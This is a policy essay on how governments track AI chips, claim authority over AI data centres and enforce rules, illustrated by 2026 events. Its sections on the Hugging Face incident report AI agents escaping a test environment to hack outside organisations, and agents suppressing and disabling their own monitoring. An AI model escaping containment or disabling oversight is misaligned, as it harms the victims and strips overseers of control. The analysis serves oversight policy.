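American lawmakers have taken up chip tracking mainly to stop smuggling. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips had ended up somewhere forbidden. The methods listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) are audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that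 all its chips are accounted for, and timed location checks like the one just described. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods.

A House committee passed a later version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, interprets it in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* as requiring only one of these methods, which the department would choose. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice.

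In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

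In early December 2026 the act was not yet law but had a good chance of passing. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) listed it among three chip bills that would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, presumably the same ones, to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had also passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling.

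The Chip Security Act would do little to help anyone monitor frontier compute inside the United States, where most AI compute is located. It applies to chips that companies export to foreign countries or transfer within them. The government might learn that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China, but it would not learn anything new about a U.S. data center such as Colossus 2.

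## Enforcing rules and responding to incidents across borders

A government that has found a data centre and worked out what its chips are doing still needs legal authority to intervene. Hosting the data centre is one source of that authority, but governments mostly relied on other sources when they responded to the AI incidents of 2026.

### Three legal hooks

The most familiar basis for a state's authority is territory. A state has authority over what happens inside its borders, and over conduct abroad that has substantial effects within them. The second basis is nationality, which lets a state give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. One data centre can therefore come under several governments at once, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025). The third is access to a market, because a government can set conditions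 for anyone who wants to sell to its residents. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, give the United States as an example of authority over developers and the European Union as an example of authority over a market.

Each hook supports different actions, provided that the government has passed a law that uses it.

| Hook | Inspect | Demand records | Fine | Switch off |
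|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes, officials can enter the building | Yes, from anyone on site | Yes, and seize local property | Yes, if necessary by cutting the power |
| Operator's nationality | Only if the host state agrees | Yes, even if the company keeps them abroad | Yes | Only by ordering the company to do it |
| Access to a market | The model, but not the building | Yes, as a condition of sale | Yes, though collecting is harder if the company has no local assets | No, but it can restrict local sales |

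If a company is willing to obey and still controls its machines, an order to its headquarters in San Francisco can stop chips in Abu Dhabi as quickly as chips in Texas. Location matters when the company refuses, when it has lost control of its systems, or when the host country tells it to do the opposite.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that laws aimed at infrastructure abroad are difficult to enforce and that other states contest them. The United States and China both require their companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it, but a host state may forbid the handover. Richardson and colleagues expect that the US government would have to negotiate its claims over foreign data centres with the host countries, as it has done over access to data since the CLOUD Act of 2018.

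Authority over Stargate UAE is split between governments because its owner, G42, is Emirati and its user, OpenAI, is American. The Emirati government could cut the site's electricity. The American government could order OpenAI to stop its own work there or block deliveries of new chips, but it could not regulate G42 as an American company. The EU could not act against the site itself, so it would have to target OpenAI's sales in Europe.

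### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the nationality hook reaches. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries. Where it found nothing clear, they searched by hand, and they reviewed every entry themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

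American companies operate 18% of these projects, but their projects account for 48% of the investment value, the study's proxy for computing capacity. Their share of AI projects is even higher.

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
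| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The unidentified projects in the bottom row are the main weakness. American companies' share of total value would be 48% if they ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Excluding the projects gives 75%, which is probably too high. Deals with Microsoft or Amazon usually make the news, so a project with no named operator is more likely to have a local one or not to have chosen one yet.

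There are other reasons for caution. The search question included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with big foreign partners. Public information about China is scarce. A dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries. Some of the planned projects may never open, since 12% of all projects in the dataset had reported serious setbacks. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before construction of Stargate UAE began. The researchers say foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but they count Chinese companies' data centres inside China as foreign. Without those, the figure is about 49%.

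Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They start with Synergy Research Group's figure of 54% for the American share of capacity and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%, or 80% if they use the share for AI projects. But the 54% covers all hyperscale capacity, so Epoch AI's estimate of 72% is a better starting point for AI. If we treat China's 10% as out of reach, 18% of the world's AI compute is in other countries. If American companies operate 56% of that 18% (the table's figure), the total is 82%. If they operate 75% (the figure without projects that have no known operator), it is 86%.

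Jurisdiction over companies based on their nationality adds perhaps 10 to 14 percentage points to the share of AI compute that the United States can already regulate through its territory. It matters more to the countries that host American companies' data centres, where about half or more of the AI compute may also be subject to US authority. This weakens the case for building those data centres in allied countries as a way to restrain the United States, because the host government gains some authority over the site while the United States keeps its own.

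### Territory, provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, 2025) separates three levels of national control: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The paper applies these levels to nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training.

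The count gives every region equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how much compute a country has. For example, the same researchers' earlier census, from October 2023, found 27 regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions that offered H100s, then the most powerful chip for training, were American, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

Few countries have all three levels. In Richardson and colleagues' data, every AI project with a known chip type used American-designed chips. A French company running a data centre in France would still depend on an American chip supplier.

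A government doesn't need all three levels of authority to oversee a site, because each supports a different task. Authority over the territory is enough to cut the power. Authority over the provider helps a government get records kept at the company's headquarters and stop one customer's work without disturbing the rest. Authority over the chip vendor has little effect on chips already installed, but it can prevent the owner from replacing or adding to them. The EU is now working on the second level, authority over the provider. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is, according to Tech Policy Press. The strictest tiers would keep foreign companies out of sensitive government work, but even a fully European provider would probably buy American chips.

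### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies are American. OpenAI's technical report and a Fortune timeline (2026) give the dates of the attack, and CyberScoop describes an earlier warning inside OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Did it help to have compute in one country? |
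|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags the agents' activity, but the test continues | No, only OpenAI saw the alert |
| 4–7 July | A service fails, OpenAI takes it offline, and tests resume three days later | No |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | No |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and begins containment | No |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | No |
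| 31 July | The European Commission says it is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | No, it relied on access to the EU market |
| 4 August | A group of state attorneys general writes to OpenAI | Slightly, since OpenAI is an American company |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | Slightly, for the same reason |
| 26 August | The research organisation METR publishes its investigation | No, the investigators needed OpenAI's offices and files |
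| October | The Commission seeks information from OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Hardly, it helped that OpenAI is based there |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations are close | No |

The companies stopped the attack themselves. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the break-in and ended it without outside help, several days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source. OpenAI noticed something wrong ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. A government with complete authority over every chip in the country would have had no reason to use it in that period, because nobody knew where the attack was coming from, although OpenAI had records that would have shown it.

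A national authority might have connected the two sooner. If Hugging Face had reported the attack on the first day, an American agency with the necessary powers could have told the big cloud companies to search their logs for unusual traffic to Hugging Face's servers. No agency did so in July. Because so few companies own most AI compute, a handful of requests would have covered most of the possible sources. Having the chips and the companies under one legal system would help, because the agency would not need another government's cooperation.

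METR's investigation depended on a different kind of access. The investigators were studying what the agents had done and why, so they needed logs and people to question, wherever the chips were. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two of its staff and a contractor from another research group worked at OpenAI over six days, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where it notes otherwise. But unlike official air crash investigators, METR had no legal right to be there, and another company could have refused. According to The Decoder, the week after OpenAI's disclosure and before this investigation was published, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

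American states also demanded answers. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues sent their letter two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which a company can't simply ignore (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Having OpenAI customers is enough for a state to take these steps, even if it has no data centre.

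California has a stronger basis for acting because OpenAI has its headquarters there. The state began investigating after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Its suit, in San Francisco Superior Court, alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state calls this a "public nuisance" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. In the complaint, the state counts the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answers that every major lab has identified the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened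 its safeguards.

A court order would bind OpenAI wherever its chips were, so this is the nationality hook at the scale of a state. It is also slow. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a judgment could take years. (Whether the federal government will leave states free to do this is a separate dispute.)

### The EU's powers over companies it doesn't host

The European Union hosts little AI compute and none of the five biggest developers, but it has a large market. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the parts of its AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, and companies based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules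 and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission can now act through its AI Office to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's own list of powers, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, doesn't include shutting down a data centre.

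Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission "may request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a company that doesn't comply, but it can't remove the model itself. Sources describe these powers differently, and each is partly right. The Next Web says that the Commission can restrict access to the European market, while Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer whom MLex (2026) interviewed, says that it can't and that fines are its strongest power. Scannell adds that a ban might not matter much if people could still reach the model online.

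The strength of such a request therefore depends on the size of the fine. The largest fine, 3% of annual revenue, is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose that a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and keeps a quarter of that as profit. Leaving the European market for a year would cost it 5% of its annual revenue, which is more than the largest fine. If it cared only about money, it would keep selling and pay the fine. In practice it might face further fines and lose customers who didn't want a supplier that was openly breaking the law. Still, this suggests that the Commission can win changes that cost a company less than a few per cent of its revenue, but will struggle to stop a model that earns more than that.

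The EU has had some success in getting information. Before it had these powers, Anthropic agreed in June to give it access to the Mythos model, though only after months of requests. By early September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026), had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission's questions cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. They include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which an inspector at a data centre would also want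 to know.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. An engineer in California can use it, so the EU may learn of a violation at a site its officials could not enter. It is less clear whether the office could follow up many such reports. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

The European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. An official in Brussels had said on 31 July that talks were under way (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), so four months of questions have not yet produced a formal case. Tech Policy Press reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents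 small technology companies, had complained around the time of the official's statement that Europe's response to the first autonomous intrusion on record was "silence". But California took almost as long to sue, even with the company on its own territory, so the delay seems to come more from building a case than from distance.

The host state can also deter enforcement by threatening economic retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A European regulator may hesitate to fine an American AI company even if it has the legal power to do so, because Washington can retaliate against industries outside AI. If the biggest AI companies came from several countries, a single government would have less reason to defend them all.

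### The dispute over research

The EU's first cases may fail regardless of location, because the AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the law doesn't make clear how it treats a model that leaves a test its developer meant to keep isolated.

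On one reading, the developer's intention decides whether a test is exempt, so a test meant to be contained remains exempt even if the containment fails. The weaker a company's containment, the more harm it could then do outside the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating such a "regulatory black hole". Another reading is that the test became a real-world one as soon as the agents reached somebody else's servers. This reading fits the purpose of the exception better, though it stretches "testing" to cover something nobody planned.

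The Commission has suggested a third route. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and thinks the law needs updating if the exemption does cover such cases. Stanciuc describes another possibility, that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far.

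Whether the exemption applies may also depend on which models were involved, because it covers only models that are not on the market. CyberScoop reports that two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that carried out most of it. OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the exemption for any model it was already selling.

The same exemption would have applied if the tests had run in a European data centre, but the host country could have used other laws. Breaking into computers is a crime in every EU member state, and local police with a warrant can enter a building and seize the machines. A country that doesn't host the chips can sometimes claim authority because it suffered the harm. MLex reported in early September that OpenAI's models had been involved in another hacking incident, aimed at a German website. Germany could investigate that incident under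 the territorial principle, although it would need American help to collect evidence in the United States.

### Who could have ordered a shutdown

If someone had realised on 10 July that the attack on Hugging Face was coming from OpenAI's test, OpenAI could have ended the test within minutes. If it hadn't, the company that owned the chips could have cut it off, because OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute. A Californian judge could have issued an emergency order, but only after someone had brought a case and presented evidence. The federal government might have found a way to intervene, as it did in June when it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. The European Commission could have done almost nothing, since a request to take a model off the market has no effect on a model that isn't for sale.

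If the chips had been in another country, that country's government could also have ordered their power to be cut. Spreading compute across more countries therefore increases the number of governments that can stop an attack. In July an extra government would have made no difference, because it would not have known about the attack either.

Turning off a whole campus would also have been disproportionate. Stargate Abilene has computing capacity equivalent to about a million H100s. A test of AI agents would probably use a small part of that, and a shutdown would make everyone else using the site lose their work. Officials would hesitate to order that on incomplete evidence. They could much more easily order a halt to one customer's jobs, but only the developer or the cloud company can carry out that order.

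Such targeted controls largely exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI models while they run, and finds that companies already use the basic technology for fifteen. But these controls work only if the company running the model cooperates, and none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Laws also lag behind these controls. The thresholds in the AI Act and similar regimes depend on how much computing went into training a model, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was running.

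Cooperation may not be enough if the company's own controls fail. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An order to headquarters works only if headquarters can still see and stop what its machines are doing. If it can't, somebody has to disconnect the machines physically, and then it matters a great deal where they are and whose officials can reach them.

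RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides emergency response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. In July, detection failed first. OpenAI's tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the test continued, and the company didn't link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. Escalation was then fairly quick, with a warning to Hugging Face on 20 July and a public statement the next day.

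Reporting deadlines would not have exposed the attack in time. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, a deadline OpenAI would have met easily. Companies could instead be required to pause a test after a serious internal alert and tell an outside authority why they are resuming it. That requirement would have applied twelve days before the attack started. Enforcing it takes authority over the developer, wherever the developer's chips are.

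The hardest case for any plan is an AI system that has copied itself onto machines its developer doesn't control. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three last resorts: shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised software to hunt the system down. The first two would do enormous collateral damage, and the third might itself be hard to control. Governments would have far better options if the system could run only on large clusters at known sites, because they could disconnect those one at a time. Physical concentration of chips would therefore help, especially if each host state had settled in advance who may give the order and who at the site will carry it out. The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control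 incidents, but the panel can only advise. An order to disconnect an American site would have to come from an American authority or from the company that runs the site.

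## Whether the host government stays an independent overseer

The United States has legal authority over most frontier compute, but this helps oversight only if officials use that authority to make AI safer. Critics who warn of political capture mean at least three different things. Officials may hold back from regulating because the country depends on the AI industry. The industry may shape the rules meant to restrain it. Or the government may use its power over the companies for its own ends. The first two make oversight too weak. In the third case, the government has enough power to oversee companies, but it may punish a company for keeping a safety limit that officials dislike.

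| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The government depends on the industry | Officials know of a danger and leave it alone to protect growth, jobs or military supplies | They impose costly measures on leading companies |
| The industry shapes the rules | Companies' drafts become law, or companies settle the rules with officials in private | Lawmakers reject or rewrite what companies propose |
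| The government bends companies to its ends | Companies that criticise the government get worse treatment than those that comply | Officials treat similar conduct alike, or courts make them do so |

### What the government gets from AI companies

Spending on AI infrastructure came to about 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. If it fell by half, the direct loss of demand would be 0.7% of GDP, about a third of the growth in an ordinary year. American output would fall by less, because much of the money is spent on imported chips and servers. Still, strict limits on large training runs could cause a drop that any president would want to avoid.

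This gives officials a motive for leniency but doesn't prove they act on it. Governments sometimes override a safety regulator to keep a vital facility running, as Canada's parliament did with a reactor in 2007. The American response to the AI incidents of 2026 looks lenient too. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the website of a third. By the end of the month, the White House had responded to the year's incidents with a voluntary agreement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

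A simpler explanation for the leniency is that this administration has opposed AI regulation from its first days. It revoked Executive Order 14110, which included reporting rules for cloud companies, in January 2025, when AI spending was much lower. Officials who think regulation does more harm than good would be lenient even if the industry were small. The government's dependence on the industry also evidently doesn't protect every company in it, even a leading one. In 2026 the government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal work, and in June it shut down Anthropic's Fable 5.

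### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

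The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for building technical safeguards |
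| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the safeguards and, if possible, have independent board members check that it is keeping its promises |

The Accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company can keep its promise just by signing a contract with one. Each company hires its own auditor, and under the terms Mascellino describes, the findings go to the company's board, which doesn't have to publish them or give them to the government. Because the Accord is voluntary, it could ask only for what the least willing signatory would accept. It also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute. The Accord therefore does little to turn cloud companies into the record keepers and enforcers that Heim and colleagues wanted.

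None of this proves that the industry has captured the government. The Accord mentions possible "laws or regulations" later, and its signatories and supporters disagree about what it is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. If the companies miss the January deadlines and the White House does nothing, that would be much better evidence of capture than the Accord's text.

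An earlier agreement is harder to judge because the government has kept it secret. On 4 August 2026, officials met the largest AI companies and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A month later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems. Large companies and officials who settle rules in private could be protecting each other, or they could be keeping details of dangerous abilities away from attackers. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which, and smaller companies can't tell whether the rules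 favour their larger rivals.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

American states have passed many AI laws, so a company that persuades Washington to do nothing may still face rules in California or New York. The Trump administration has tried to change that. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money.

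An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The White House tried again in 2026 with a legislative proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the law database AGORA. It was still a proposal in July 2026.

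Some of the pressure comes from the industry, including Anthropic, the company best known for asking for regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would override some state laws, let evaluators work without a licence, and allow the government to block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates said the main bill already before Congress was stronger. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

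Anthropic's draft legislation is a good example of an attempt to shape the rules. If Congress had passed it unchanged, that would have been evidence of capture, but the draft leaked, critics attacked it, and the company retreated before any vote. That was partly luck, because many drafts exchanged between lawmakers and lobbyists never leak.

A single federal law could replace fifty sets of rules with one strict one, which inspectors might find easier to enforce. But it would weaken oversight if it removed state rules without putting anything equally strong in their place. States would then lose much of their ability to act when the federal government doesn't, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

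### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute provides the best evidence on whether the government makes companies serve its own ends. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

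That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude could not yet make life-and-death decisions reliably. It also argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen how much surveillance AI would make possible.

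On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which implied it was a danger to national security, and bar it from working with the department or any of its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, which implied it was essential.

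Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man cited a law that gave him this power, according to the court opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

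The formal letters that followed were much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letters affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Government lawyers later told the court that a contractor could keep using Claude for other work. But for a while, customers had to decide whether to trust a public post from the defence secretary or their own lawyers' reading of the statute.

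Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it stops working |
| Does the company have to mean harm? | Yes | No |
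| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the label, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | On 25 September, the judges upheld the other label by two to one |

Lin found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them. She also found it undisputed that the company can't access Claude once the department has installed it, and has no technical way to enforce its two restrictions. Even after the February announcements, the department kept negotiating and wrote that the two sides were "very close". She thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating.

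The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but thought its intentions didn't matter under the other law. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the department can't keep using an old version indefinitely. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deception and subversion, and that an openly stated restriction is neither. She warned that otherwise the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of both opinions.

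The government has a serious argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Both courts, and Anthropic itself, agreed that the department could buy from someone else. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Ending the contract would therefore be weak evidence of capture. The ban across all agencies and the order to contractors are much stronger evidence, because the department could have stopped using Claude without either.

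Davidson and Hadshar prefer several AI projects to one because rivals can expose each other's wrongdoing. But this dispute suggests that when several companies can supply the same thing, the government depends less on each and can more easily punish one that refuses its demands.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum that justified labelling Anthropic a risk, is now a vice chair of the task force that set the Accord's deadlines with the companies, including Anthropic. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. A company that discusses its safety problems with these officials is also talking to representatives of an important customer that has tried to punish a supplier.

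### How well the courts protected Anthropic

Lin's first order blocked the ban and the boycott on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. It explicitly left the department free to change suppliers (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). Her final judgment took another five months. This is quick for a lawsuit against the president, and the case shows that an American company can challenge the government and win.

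The protection is incomplete, though. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to win, and would have had good reason to give in immediately.

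Employees of OpenAI and Google, industry associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges publicly supported Anthropic by filing or joining briefs in the Washington case. We would expect far fewer if the government had frightened the industry into silence. But Lin also found that the government's actions had chilled speech, and the briefs don't show how many people stayed quiet. Chilled speech matters for monitoring because regulators and the public learn much of what they know about AI risks from the people who build the systems.

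### Permits for gas turbines in Memphis

Local governments can also restrain a company, and they have direct power over its buildings. In 2024, xAI brought portable gas turbines to Colossus 1, its first campus in Memphis, and ran them without air-pollution permits. The Shelby County Health Department said turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year did not need permits.

The county issued a permit only in July 2025. By then the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had published the aerial photographs that revealed the extra turbines, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had said it intended to sue. The company must now stay within the permit's pollution limits.

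The county's oversight worked in the end, but outsiders counted the turbines, and xAI had about a year of extra electricity before the limits applied. All three mechanisms can operate locally too. The mayor of Memphis supported the project and looked forward to the tax revenue, a small version of the national government's dependence on AI spending. In Mississippi, where xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, state regulators also let it run them temporarily without a permit. A company that dislikes one local authority can sometimes choose another a few miles away.

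County officials were judging engine emissions. They had no authority to ask what the chips were being used to train, and probably no staff who could have understood the answer. Local permitting can delay or stop a campus, as the campaigns for data-centre moratoria also show, but it can't replace a regulator who understands AI. It is most useful for gathering information and for giving local officials a veto over construction that is independent of Washington. Even Trump's December 2025 order largely left this local power in place. It called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but directed the drafters to exempt state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

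### China and the United Arab Emirates

The American checks look stronger beside those in other countries that host or plan large AI sites. Chinese developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, so China has more binding AI rules than the American federal government does. But the Communist Party controls both the regulator and the courts, so a Chinese company that refused a military contract on grounds of conscience could not expect a judge to rule that the defence minister had broken the law.

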